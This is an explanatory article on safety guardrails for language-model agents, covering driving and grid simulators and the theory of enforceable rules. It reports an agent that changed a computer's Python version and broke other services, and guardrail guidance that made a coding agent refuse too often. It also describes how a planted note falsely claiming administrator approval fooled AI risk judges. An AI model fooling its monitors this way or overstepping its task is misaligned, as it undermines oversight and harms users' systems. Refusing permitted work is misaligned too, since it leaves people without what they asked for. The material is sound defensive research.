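A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. ReGuard starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. After training, each score instead estimates the corresponding answer's safety value, the same quantity that the racing car's filter learned.

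ReGuard uses the same scores to monitor the agent and to choose a fallback. If the agent's proposed answer, such as steering straight ahead, scores above zero, ReGuard lets it through. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the highest-scoring answer. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so one guardrail can protect several different models.

ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator, which reports the margin after each action. Nobody has to label sentences as safe or unsafe. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

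Developers who train language models this way usually penalise them for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps their language sensible. Pandya and colleagues could not use this penalty, because it would have shifted the scores so that zero no longer separated safe answers from unsafe ones. Instead, they restricted ReGuard to tokens that were likely under the original model.

ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight test carts. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training, did the same, while three small Llama models each met it in four or five. With only eight carts, each one changes the result by 12.5 percentage points, so the test can't establish much. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had seen enough similar material on the web to find good recoveries.

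In the cart described above, GPT-4o and ReGuard both ended with a total of $40.94. GPT-4o removed the most expensive items first. ReGuard began with the $14.47 item, after which only one pair of items would fit the budget. That choice was still safe, but it left no room for a later mistake.

### A car that can only steer

The simulated car travels at a constant 10 metres per second towards a goal 90 metres down the track, past two fixed, round obstacles. It can't brake. Every half second, the agent reads a description of the distances and angles and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues chose this as a test problem because they could compute a nearly ideal filter to compare with ReGuard.

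In the first test, each guardrail drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the car's true position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22.8% | 76.8% |

Even the filter with the true state failed in 13.2 per cent of runs, presumably because many runs started in positions where failure was unavoidable. If so, ReGuard added fewer than six percentage points of avoidable failures, although it worked only from text.

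The untrained models judged individual actions poorly. GPT-5 approved only 2 per cent of the actions that turned out to be safe, while Llama-3.1-70B approved about 95 per cent of all actions. GPT-4o was wrong nearly every time. Guessing would have worked better, so the wording of the question may partly explain this. Newer models with more time to reason might also do better.

ReGuard approved 99 per cent of the actions after which its own corrections kept the car safe, but flagged only 56 per cent of those after which its corrections failed. It was almost always right about which situations even an ideal driver could not escape, with an accuracy score of 0.99 out of 1. It still misses cases because it makes the corrections itself, and it drives less skilfully than the ideal driver on which its scores are based. A designer could compensate by making ReGuard intervene while the score is still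 slightly above zero, but it would then intervene more often.

### The guardrail with the fewest crashes

In a second test, three Llama models of different sizes did the driving, and the guardrails intervened only when they detected danger. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a widely used monitor for language models. LlamaGuard had not been trained on driving, so they trained an equivalent on 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next state was a failure.

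LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate with all three drivers, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, an option the car did not have. Pandya and colleagues write that this lets the guardrail "cheat". With LlamaGuard, the share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail, whereas ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver. The failure rate means little without the success rate, because a guardrail that ended every run at the start would never record a crash.

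Pandya and colleagues then gave LlamaGuard a fallback. One candidate was a driver they had trained to imitate the filter that used the true state. This driver reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way, but success barely improved when LlamaGuard triggered the switch to it.

This is because, on the scale the agent sees, the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. A car heading for the centre of an obstacle can avoid it only if the centre of the car's turning circle is at least 22 metres from the centre of the obstacle. The car must therefore start turning at least √(22² − 12²) − 10, or about 8.4, metres from the obstacle's edge.

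The car covers 5 metres between decisions. At 9 metres, it can still turn away, but a monitor that looks one step ahead predicts no collision and allows it to go straight. At the next decision, the car is 4 metres away and the monitor raises the alarm, but even a perfect driver could no longer avoid the collision. A monitor that suits this fallback has to block going straight once the car is 13.4 metres away, because one more step would bring it within 8.4 metres, too close for the fallback to work.

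The right moment to intervene depends on the fallback as well as the hazard. If the fallback could only turn in a circle of 24 metres' radius, it would need about 14.1 metres, and the monitor would have to intervene from 19.1 metres. A monitor will intervene too late if it overestimates its fallback, and needlessly if it underestimates it. Auto GCAS avoids this problem on the F-16 by testing the manoeuvre it is about to fly. ReGuard learns detection and correction together, which brings them much closer than LlamaGuard's, though the 56 per cent figure shows that they still don't match.

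### Advice to a simulated driver

In the third setting, the guardrail could only write a sentence of advice to the driver, a simulated human played by another Llama model, who then decided what to do. One version of the driver had no particular personality. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something different from what the guardrail recommended.

The filter with the true state gave ReGuard the correct action, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it. Its instructions also mentioned that the second driver insisted on urgency. When ReGuard advised at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 84.9 per cent of runs, compared with 82.4 per cent when an untrained copy of the same small model gave the advice. The second driver reached it in 53.3 per cent of runs with ReGuard and 42.9 per cent with the untrained copy.

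It also worked as a filter that spoke up only when the driver's intended action looked dangerous.

| Simulated driver | Reached the goal, alone / with ReGuard | Failed, alone / with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% / 64.2% | 54.7% / 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Obeys only urgent advice | 26.4% / 41.6% | 67.8% / 57.1% | 72.4% |

The second driver still failed in more than half of the runs, although the adviser had the right answer every time. As with the pilots who misread "adjust vertical speed", a correct restriction helps only if the person at the controls follows it. This experiment can't show whether real drivers would be easier or harder to persuade than a language model playing one.

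### Predicting consequences without a simulator

ReGuard learns from a simulator that gives the outcome of each action. Such a simulator is feasible for a shopping cart and two round obstacles, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agents work in settings where no reliable simulator exists. They also trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure and offer no formal guarantee of safety.

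Robotics researchers are working on both limits. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters that learn inside a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the robot's situation will change. These filters recognise failure from labelled examples, and they can inherit the world model's mistakes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a single filter that takes its constraint as a written instruction and adapts to new constraints without retraining.

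*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate computers. It predicts in words what an action will do now and later, then checks the prediction against written policies. Chen and colleagues observed one agent change a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get a project running. The change looked harmless but broke other services that depended on the old version. If every action the agent suggests looks too risky, SafePred returns the reasons and prompts the agent for another. An operator can change the policies by editing a document. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6 per cent on two benchmarks.

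*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes dangerous tools from the list before the agent chooses, which is a form of masking. It counts doomed states as unsafe. On a benchmark of simulated tools, it raised the safety score of an agent based on GPT-4o from 0.42 to 0.99, while the agent's usefulness score fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. A rival method reached 0.89 for safety but cut usefulness to 0.09. Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from the same benchmark, so the system might do less well with unfamiliar ones.

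Other designs leave the correction to the agent. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that guardrails which detect a problem and abort increase safety but reduce useful work, whereas giving the agent feedback improved both. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent that receives a warning can refuse or revise its action, and the guardrail checks any revision. The designer doesn't have to build a fallback, but the agent must be able to find a safe alternative.

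Even guidance without enforcement can make an agent stop too often. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned records of past failures into instructions for a coding agent. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent, but the share of successful runs rose only from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent. They identify excessive refusal as the main limitation.

The broadest test of predictive guardrails so far is less encouraging. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more recent models predict the consequences of their own proposed actions. A gate blocked any action whose predicted consequences were unacceptable and prompted the model to revise it. The table gives results without and with the gate for office-style computer work and simulated household tasks.

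| Agent | Computer work: safety score | Computer work: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

The gate made computer work safer for all four models, but only Gemini clearly benefited on household tasks. The gate also made the agents process about 6.3 times as much text on computer work. Predictions further into the future tended to miss more risks, which is a serious weakness in a guardrail meant to catch delayed harm.

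ReGuard learned its predictions from outcomes, while Zhao and colleagues used general models without such training, so these results don't refute ReGuard. Models without that training also judged actions badly in the driving test. But the results make the lack of a simulator more important, since asking a newer model to imagine the consequences does not reliably replace one.

Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B on computer work. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the genuine ones, but the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, and the same is true of a car whose simulation has ended.

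A further test replaced the prediction with a trial run of each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the task. The trial run checked what the next action would do, but not whether the agent could still avoid a violation afterwards.

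## A power grid already in violation

On a power grid, the violation may come before any program can intervene. A fault or a jump in demand can overload a line, which then heats up until somebody reduces the flow through it.

A stop rule would leave the line overloaded. A selective block that permits only actions ending in the safe set would do the same if the way back takes several steps, as in the burning corridor. The makers of robot arms avoid this by switching off the position limits and letting a person steer. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a check in force throughout the retreat. A language model proposes new grid settings, and a program tries each proposal in a simulator before applying it.

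### Eight steps with three attempts each

The test grid comes from *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), a set of tools for simulating local electricity networks. The grid has six nodes, three consumers, a solar generator, a wind generator, a battery and a fossil-fuel generator that balances supply and demand. The agent can limit the solar and wind output and charge or discharge the battery. On a windy night with little demand, for example, the wind generator overloads the lines unless the agent limits its output. In the morning, a garage full of charging electric cars overloads the lines on another route unless the battery supplies part of the power.

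A single repair often leaves some violations in place. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had one attempt to repair a simulated grid. It removed every violation in 23.1 per cent of the scenarios on a 30-node network and in none on the 14-node and 57-node networks.

In SiLR, the model has eight steps. At each step, it reads the grid's state and proposes an action. The program applies the action to a copy of the simulated grid, calculates the new power flows and compares them with the present ones. This check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds. If the action passes, the program applies it to the grid itself. Otherwise, the model may try again from the same state, up to a total of three proposals per step.

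The check therefore affects the model's search as well as filtering out bad actions, because the model has to look for an alternative after a rejection and continues from the grid's new state after an admission. A rule that admits a poor action early can lead the model to a state where it finds no further improvement.

### Three rules for the same proposal

Zhou and colleagues compare three main rules for admitting an action.

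- The **strict rule** admits an action only if no line is overloaded afterwards.
- The **score rule** adds up the overloads on all lines and admits an action if the total does not rise, or rises by no more than a small percentage.
- The **line-by-line rule**, which SiLR uses, admits an action only if it overloads no new line and makes no overloaded line materially worse.

Suppose lines A and B each carry 10 percentage points more than their rating, and line C is within its limit. The table shows how the rules treat five possible results when the score rule has no percentage allowance.

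| Overloads on A, B and C after the action | Total | Strict rule | Score rule | Line-by-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| 8, 10, 0 | 18 | Reject | Admit | Admit |
| 10.4, 2, 0 | 12.4 | Reject | Admit | Admit |
| 19, 0.1, 0 | 19.1 | Reject | Admit | Reject |
| 5, 5, 3 | 13 | Reject | Admit | Reject |

The line-by-line rule is meant to prevent trades like the fourth result. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but the overload on A nearly doubles. Each line heats according to its own load, so relieving B does not protect A.

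In the last row, an engineer might well prefer three small overloads to two large ones, but the line-by-line rule forbids the change because C was previously within its limit. The rule can be applied without deciding how much overload on C would be worth accepting to relieve A and B, but it also blocks that trade when it would be a good one.

Work in this field often reduces all violations to a single score. Henry and Ernst's simulator bases an agent's reward on the energy lost plus one penalty for all violations combined. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes a repair agent whose results count as an improvement if the grid ends up with fewer violations, so replacing two slight overloads with one severe overload would count as an improvement.

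### Why a better score doesn't solve the problem

A designer might try to repair the score rule by giving some lines more weight or by looking only at the worst overload. Zhou and colleagues prove that no such change can work, using two states of a grid:

- In state X, line A has an overload of 2 and line B has none.
- In state Y, lines A and B each have an overload of 0.9.

Neither X nor Y is better than the other on every line, so the line-by-line rule forbids moving between them in either direction. Moving from X to Y overloads B, and moving from Y to X raises the overload on A from 0.9 to 2.

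If any method is used to score the states, with lower scores being better, then either X scores no higher than Y or Y scores no higher than X. A rule that allows every move that does not raise the score must therefore allow at least one of the two forbidden moves. Letting the score rise slightly only allows more moves.

If the score is the sum of the overloads, X scores 2 and Y scores 1.8, so the rule allows the move to Y. Scoring by the worst single overload gives the same result. If the score instead counts the overloaded lines first and uses the sum only to break ties, X ranks better because it has one overloaded line and Y has two, so the rule allows the move to X.

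The proof covers scores that a program assigns to each state separately. A single number calculated from both states together can reproduce the rule exactly. The program finds the largest increase in overload on any line and admits the action only if that number is zero or less. But this calculation still requires the overload on every line before and after the action. The score rule fails because it discards this information before comparing the states.

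### A guarantee with some slack

Every admitted action either keeps the set of overloaded lines the same or removes lines from it. So whatever the model proposes, no line outside the original set becomes overloaded, and a line that has returned within its limit stays there. SiLR also prevented harm in tests where Zhou and colleagues manipulated the model's instructions or the information it received.

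The limit on how bad each overload may become is looser. An overload of size σ may grow in one step to 1.05σ or to σ + 0.001, whichever is larger. The 5 per cent allows for the agent's limited choice of settings, since the nearest available setting may make one line slightly worse while it helps the others. The 0.001 allows for rounding errors in the calculation. These allowances add up, and after t steps an overload that started at σ₀ can be at most

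1.05^t σ₀ + 0.001 × (1.05^t − 1)/0.05

After eight steps, an overload of 10 could have grown to about 14.8. Some later tests allowed 32 steps, enough for it to reach almost 48. Such growth is unlikely if the model is choosing actions to relieve the overloads, but the rule allows it. A designer could prevent it by also comparing each overload with its original size. The rule gives no slack to lines within their limits, so an action that takes a line from 99.9 to 100.1 per cent of its rating fails the check, however much it relieves other lines.

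The rule also doesn't require progress. An action that changes nothing passes, so a model can use up all its steps without reducing a single overload. The barrier function for the car, by contrast, required the margin to rise outside the safe set. A similar requirement here would rule out idle steps, but also any step that prepares for a later improvement without yet relieving a line.

### Recoveries under each rule

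Zhou and colleagues first ran three scenarios seven times each with Qwen3-14B, an open language model. They then ran all 24 scenarios in their benchmark five times each. An episode counts as recovered if it ends with no violations. The table includes a rule they based on an earlier system, Grid-Agent. This rule forbids new overloads but lets existing ones grow.

| Rule | Three scenarios | Full benchmark |
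|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 of 21 | Not reported |
| Strict rule | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Best version of the score rule | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No new overloads | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| Line-by-line rule | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The strict rule allowed no recoveries because every chosen scenario needs more than one action, and the rule forbids all but the last. More surprisingly, the model that recovered every time under the line-by-line rule recovered only once without a check, when the program applied whatever the model proposed first. Rejections evidently led it to better actions.

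Relaxing the score rule did not help much. Of 21 episodes, 5 recovered when the total could not rise at all, 9 when it could rise by 5 per cent, and 7 when it could rise by 10 or 20 per cent. In one scenario, the failed episodes typically reduced the total and then got stuck. The average final total was 5.94, compared with 17.59 without intervention. When Zhou and colleagues started a conventional planning program from such a stuck state, it removed the remaining overloads, so recovery was possible but the model failed to find the actions needed.

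The score rule recovered 80 per cent of episodes on the full benchmark, compared with 43 per cent on the three selected scenarios. The full benchmark is the fairer comparison. Repeated runs of one scenario add little evidence, because the model ran at a setting that removes deliberate randomness. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted each of the 24 scenarios as a single observation, and the line-by-line rule's advantage over the score rule was still statistically significant.

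Most of that advantage comes from the ban on new overloads, which was enough for 113 of 120 recoveries. The ban on worsening existing overloads added only seven, but it limits the harm done during recovery. This mattered more when the grid had voltage limits as well as line limits. Zhou and colleagues listed 42,410 physically unsafe actions from such states. The rule against new violations allowed 63.2 per cent of them, the score rules allowed between 40.6 and 53.6 per cent, and the line-by-line rule allowed none. The last result is nearly true by definition, since the unsafe actions appear to be those that create or worsen a violation, so the other figures are more informative. In the two hardest scenarios of this kind, every recovery under a score rule included unsafe steps, and in the worst case the load on one line rose from 212 to 282 per cent of its rating.

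Only 24 of the 600 scenarios that Zhou and colleagues generated were suitable for the benchmark. Of the rest, 171 were trivial, 153 needed one action, and in 252 the planning program apparently could not remove every violation. In those 252, the line-by-line rule would still permit partial relief, whereas the strict rule would permit nothing. The benchmark doesn't test how well the model would act under the line-by-line rule in these cases.

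### Other models and a second system

Three other language models gave the same result on the three grid scenarios. The grid recovered in all 15 episodes under the line-by-line rule and in none under the strict rule. Zhou and colleagues then applied both rules to CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. Here the violations were batteries charged too high or too low and buildings that sent too much power into the network.

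| Model | Strict rule | Line-by-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The strict rule succeeded only in the one scenario that a single action could solve. Qwen3-8B recovered in all 15 episodes when it had 16 steps instead of 8. All of Gemma's failures came from one scenario, in which the program accepted every proposal but the model never took the final action. Because the rule does not require progress, recovery depends on the quality of the proposals.

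Zhou and colleagues also used the line-by-line comparison as a reward to train Qwen3-8B, and then tested the model without any check. On the nine hardest grid scenarios, it recovered in 84.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 77.8 per cent before training, but the difference could be due to chance. On 15 scenarios not seen in training, it recovered in 14, compared with nine before. Training the model instead to reduce the number of violations lowered its recovery rate on the hardest scenarios to 66.7 per cent. One reason may be that the number rarely changes. Across 98 per cent of the range of possible adjustments, reducing an overload did not eliminate it, so the model received no credit.

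### When the simulator is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the grid responds exactly as the simulated copy did. In these experiments it always does, because the "real" grid is the same simulator. Demand follows a fixed daily pattern, and the agent can see the grid's complete state. Henry and Ernst write that operators of local networks rarely have such complete information.

A small error in the simulator can break the guarantee. If it predicts that a line will carry 99 per cent of its rating and the true figure is 101, the program allows an action that overloads a new line. Henry and Ernst suggest setting stricter limits in the simulator than on the real network. But a simulator with a 95 per cent limit will also reject useful actions that would load a line to 97 per cent.

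Even with an exact simulator, the rule protects only the limits it compares. A line at 60 per cent of its rating and a line at 99 per cent both have an overload of zero, so the rule permits an action that uses up almost all of a line's remaining margin. The car's barrier function, by contrast, limits how fast the margin can shrink while the car is still safe.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how this can matter. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, operators first damped oscillations in the grid with measures that also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range, so a rule that blocks only new or worse violations would have allowed these measures. In Spain, however, the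 upper voltage limit was only slightly below the level at which generators disconnect.

Generators then began to disconnect because of high voltage. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Each disconnection was in effect a stop rule that protected one plant but left the rest of the grid worse off. Automatic systems also disconnected customers, but this could not prevent a blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, so a better check on the measures against oscillation might not have prevented it.

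### When the way back is worse at first

The line-by-line rule also assumes that the agent can recover without making any line worse on the way, which isn't always possible. Suppose two substations can each supply 10 megawatts, and the operator can move customers between them one at a time. The north substation supplies customers who need 7 and 4 megawatts, and the south substation supplies customers who need 6 and 3.

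| Stage | North substation | South substation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 + 4 = 11, over by 1 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| After moving the 4-megawatt customer south | 7 | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13, over by 3 |
| After moving the 3-megawatt customer north | 7 + 3 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

Two moves would solve the problem, but the line-by-line rule forbids the first because it overloads the south substation. Starting with the 3-megawatt customer would raise the north substation's overload from 1 megawatt to 4, and moving either of the larger customers would be worse. The rule therefore rejects every move and acts as a stop rule, leaving the north substation overloaded. The strict rule and the score rule also fail, because every first move leaves an overload and raises the total.

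Zhou and colleagues looked for this problem in 689 states from their own scenarios in which the grid violated both voltage and line limits. In every one, they found a sequence of actions that the line-by-line rule would allow at each step. But they had included only states from which a planning program could already recover, and all of them were on the same small grid. The result does not show that such a path exists on other networks.

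Checking this for a large network may be impractical. In *On the Complexity of Reconfiguration Problems*, Ito, Demaine and colleagues prove that a closely related problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. The problem is to decide whether an operator can get from one working arrangement of customers and power stations to another by moving one customer at a time, without ever overloading a station.

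The answer also depends on what counts as one action. If the operator could move both customers at the same instant, the line-by-line rule would apply only to the final arrangement and allow it. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), the system behind the rule against new overloads, checks several actions together. Its language model proposes a plan, and the program runs the whole plan in a simulator, then undoes it if the grid has not improved or has new violations at the end. Grid-Agent resolved every test scenario with four of the six language models tested. This kind of check would accept the exchange of customers, but if the real switches operate one after the other, the south substation still has to carry 13 megawatts between the two moves.

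The operator could instead disconnect the 4-megawatt customer, move the 3-megawatt customer north, and then reconnect the 4-megawatt customer to the south substation. Neither substation would be overloaded after the first action, but one customer would briefly have no power. Zhang and colleagues count a disconnected part of the network as a violation, and a line-by-line rule with the same list of violations would also forbid this route. Whether the operator has a permitted way back therefore depends partly on what the designer counts as harm.

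A rule could also look several steps ahead. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a method that identifies the states from which a car can return, through a finite sequence of recovery actions, to where its original driving policy is safe. The method then changes the policy so that the car returns as quickly as possible. For the two substations, looking two steps ahead would be enough to find the exchange. The designer would then have to specify how large an overload the south substation can withstand and for how long, and what the operator should do if the second switch fails to move. The line-by-line rule doesn't need this information because it never permits the overload.

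## An email and payments assistant: what a block and a stop each need specified

A power line has a rating, and a simulator can calculate how far an action would push the load beyond it. Rules for software agents often depend on something harder to measure, such as whether an email gives away private information. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a program can enforce on an agent that acts through software tools. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user under three rules:

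- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- It must send nothing further after the user revokes its access.

Nobody can recall a sent email, and a transfer may be just as final, so any check has to come before the action.

### Halting the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the next one. It cannot allow a violation on the assumption that the program will correct it later, because the program might stop first. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules like the water tank's, where every violation is definite and final.

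All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. For the revocation rule, the monitor only has to store whether the user has revoked access.

Halting cannot enforce every safety property, however. Suppose the assistant must pay each invoice within 30 days. A missed deadline is a definite violation, but terminating the assistant guarantees one, because the deadline still arrives and the invoice goes unpaid. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Halting would enforce that rule if it counted the program's own steps instead of seconds.

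Schneider also considered notifying the program of the attempted violation so that it could take a different action. This option does not extend the set of enforceable rules, so the only advantage of a selective block over halting is that the program can continue working afterwards.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat a monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. Besides halting the program, an editor may suppress single actions, insert new ones or do both. They set two requirements for a good monitor:

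- It is *sound* if everything it lets through obeys the rule.
- It is *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Ligatti and colleagues assume that a program that has done nothing has broken no rule, so a monitor that blocks every action is always sound. Transparency is harder to achieve, and it is close to what shield designers call maximal permissiveness.

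Editing can enforce some rules that halting cannot. In one of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket either before or after they board. When a passenger tries to board first, a monitor that can only halt must either allow it, in which case the passenger may never show a ticket, or refuse, and perhaps stop someone who would have shown one later. An editor can insert "show the ticket to the driver" before the passenger boards. If the passenger shows the ticket again later, this does no harm, because a second showing is redundant under the rule.

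The advantage disappears if the monitor must pass on every acceptable action immediately and unchanged. Then, if the program can perform its actions in any order, monitors that halt, suppress or insert all enforce exactly the safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues consider this requirement the right standard for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they choose the next. An assistant that checks a bank balance before paying a bill is such a program.

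### Blocking single tool calls

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, requests to run software with certain inputs, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount. Ray's *gate* examines each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. The gate must be sound. It must also be strictly transparent, which means that if the whole proposed sequence obeys the rule, every call in it goes through unchanged.

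Ray first assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any question of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate can then enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which histories are still acceptable.

One half of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the history and blocks any call that would complete a violation. The gate is sound because a sequence can violate a safety property only at a specific call, which the gate blocks. It is transparent because an acceptable sequence contains no such call.

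For the other half, suppose that a transparent gate is meant to enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of calls is forbidden but never passes a point of no return, meaning that its calls up to any point are also the beginning of some acceptable sequence. Transparency requires the gate to allow those calls, because it cannot distinguish the two sequences at that point. The gate therefore allows every call in the forbidden sequence, so it isn't sound.

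Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to allow a payment because the confirmation may still come, even though it may never arrive. An editor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, if the agent could wait. A designer who has only a gate can instead require the confirmation before the payment. The new rule is a safety property, but it forbids some payments that the original rule would have accepted.

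This model has no doomed states, because a blocked call has no effect outside the program and the assistant can't break any of its three rules by doing nothing. The gate therefore only has to check the next call, as in MASE, which had a guaranteed emergency stop. This simplification would fail if a payment had a deadline, or in a task like steering, where refusing to act causes a crash.

### What the designer has to specify

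A stop rule needs a trigger and a harmless halted state. The assistant's halted state is usually harmless, because it sends no email and moves no money. But if the assistant stops after cancelling one flight and before booking another, its user has no flight. A selective block needs more information than a stop rule.

| What the designer has to know | Stop rule | Selective block |
|---|---|---|
| When to intervene | A trigger, which can be crude | A judgement on every call |
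| What the actions mean | Enough to recognise the trigger | Every tool that can send data or move money |
| What has already happened | Only what the trigger depends on | Everything that affects a rule, such as earlier transfers |
| What can happen next | That the halted state is harmless | The effects of every action that remains available |

A stop rule is easier to specify than a block only if its trigger is simpler than the rule it enforces. If the trigger is "the next transfer would exceed the cap", the designer needs the same records as for a block. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, so a designer can simplify the trigger by making it stricter.

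Suppose the cap is $500 per recipient per day. The designer could halt the assistant before the day's transfers to all recipients total more than $500. No single recipient could then receive more than $500, and the monitor would need to track only one running total. But an assistant that had sent $300 to a landlord and then tried to send $250 to an electrician would halt, even though neither payment breaks the cap.

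A block could use the same crude test, refusing the transfer to the electrician while the assistant keeps answering emails. Its designer wouldn't need the separate totals but would still have to consider what the assistant can do next. After a block on an email with personal data, the assistant might put the same data in a shared calendar. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the designer has to find them all. A stop rule's trigger can also miss a hidden route, but once the stop takes effect, the remaining routes no longer matter.

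### A counter for the cap

To enforce the exact cap, the gate keeps a daily total of the transfers it has allowed to each recipient. It allows a new transfer if the resulting total would be no more than the cap. With a cap of $500 and $300 already sent, it blocks a transfer of $250 but still allows one of $200.

Even this simple rule depends on how "day" and "recipient" are defined. A trusted clock has to supply the date, because an assistant that supplied its own could start a new allowance at any time. If the gate tracks payments by account number, a person with two accounts can receive $1,000 in a day.

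A designer may also want to test a set of rules for mistakes, such as by checking whether they could ever block anything. Ray proves that a program can always answer this question for rules like the cap, which compare totals that only rise with fixed amounts. If a rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules. A gate could still enforce those rules, but its designer could not always rely on a program to check them in this way.

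### A judge for personal data

A counter cannot detect personal data in an email, so Ray adds a *judge*, typically a language model, that scores the risk of each call. The gate blocks any call that scores above a threshold. The judge's mistakes are either *misses*, which let violations through, or *false blocks*, which stop acceptable calls. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

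The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any test can achieve for a given rate of misses and given information. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot beat this limit, but better information, such as who asked for the email, can lower it.

A judge also has to use that information. Ray constructed 123 pairs of cases with identical agent actions and instruction wording. In each pair, one instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and the other came from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both cases the same score in the other 108.

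A gate that misses few violations can also block many acceptable tasks. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short task descriptions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With the threshold set to keep misses below 10 per cent, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of acceptable tasks. With the limit on misses set at 5 per cent, the gate blocked everything, whichever judge it used.

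The small sample explains much of this. Each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 known violations, too few to certify a miss rate of 5 per cent, so the method defaulted to blocking everything. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, with the miss rate limited to 10 per cent, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4 per cent of violations and blocked only 3 per cent of acceptable calls. A designer therefore has to measure the trade-off for each judge and each kind of task, using many examples of violations.

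Small miss rates add up over many violations, as small risks do over many steps. To keep the chance that any of 20 independent violations gets through below 5 per cent, the judge can miss no more than about one violation in 400.

An attacker can make misses much more common. Ray added a short note to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. The note would not affect the gate for the cap, which reads only the recipient, the amount and the date.

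### What the agent does after a block

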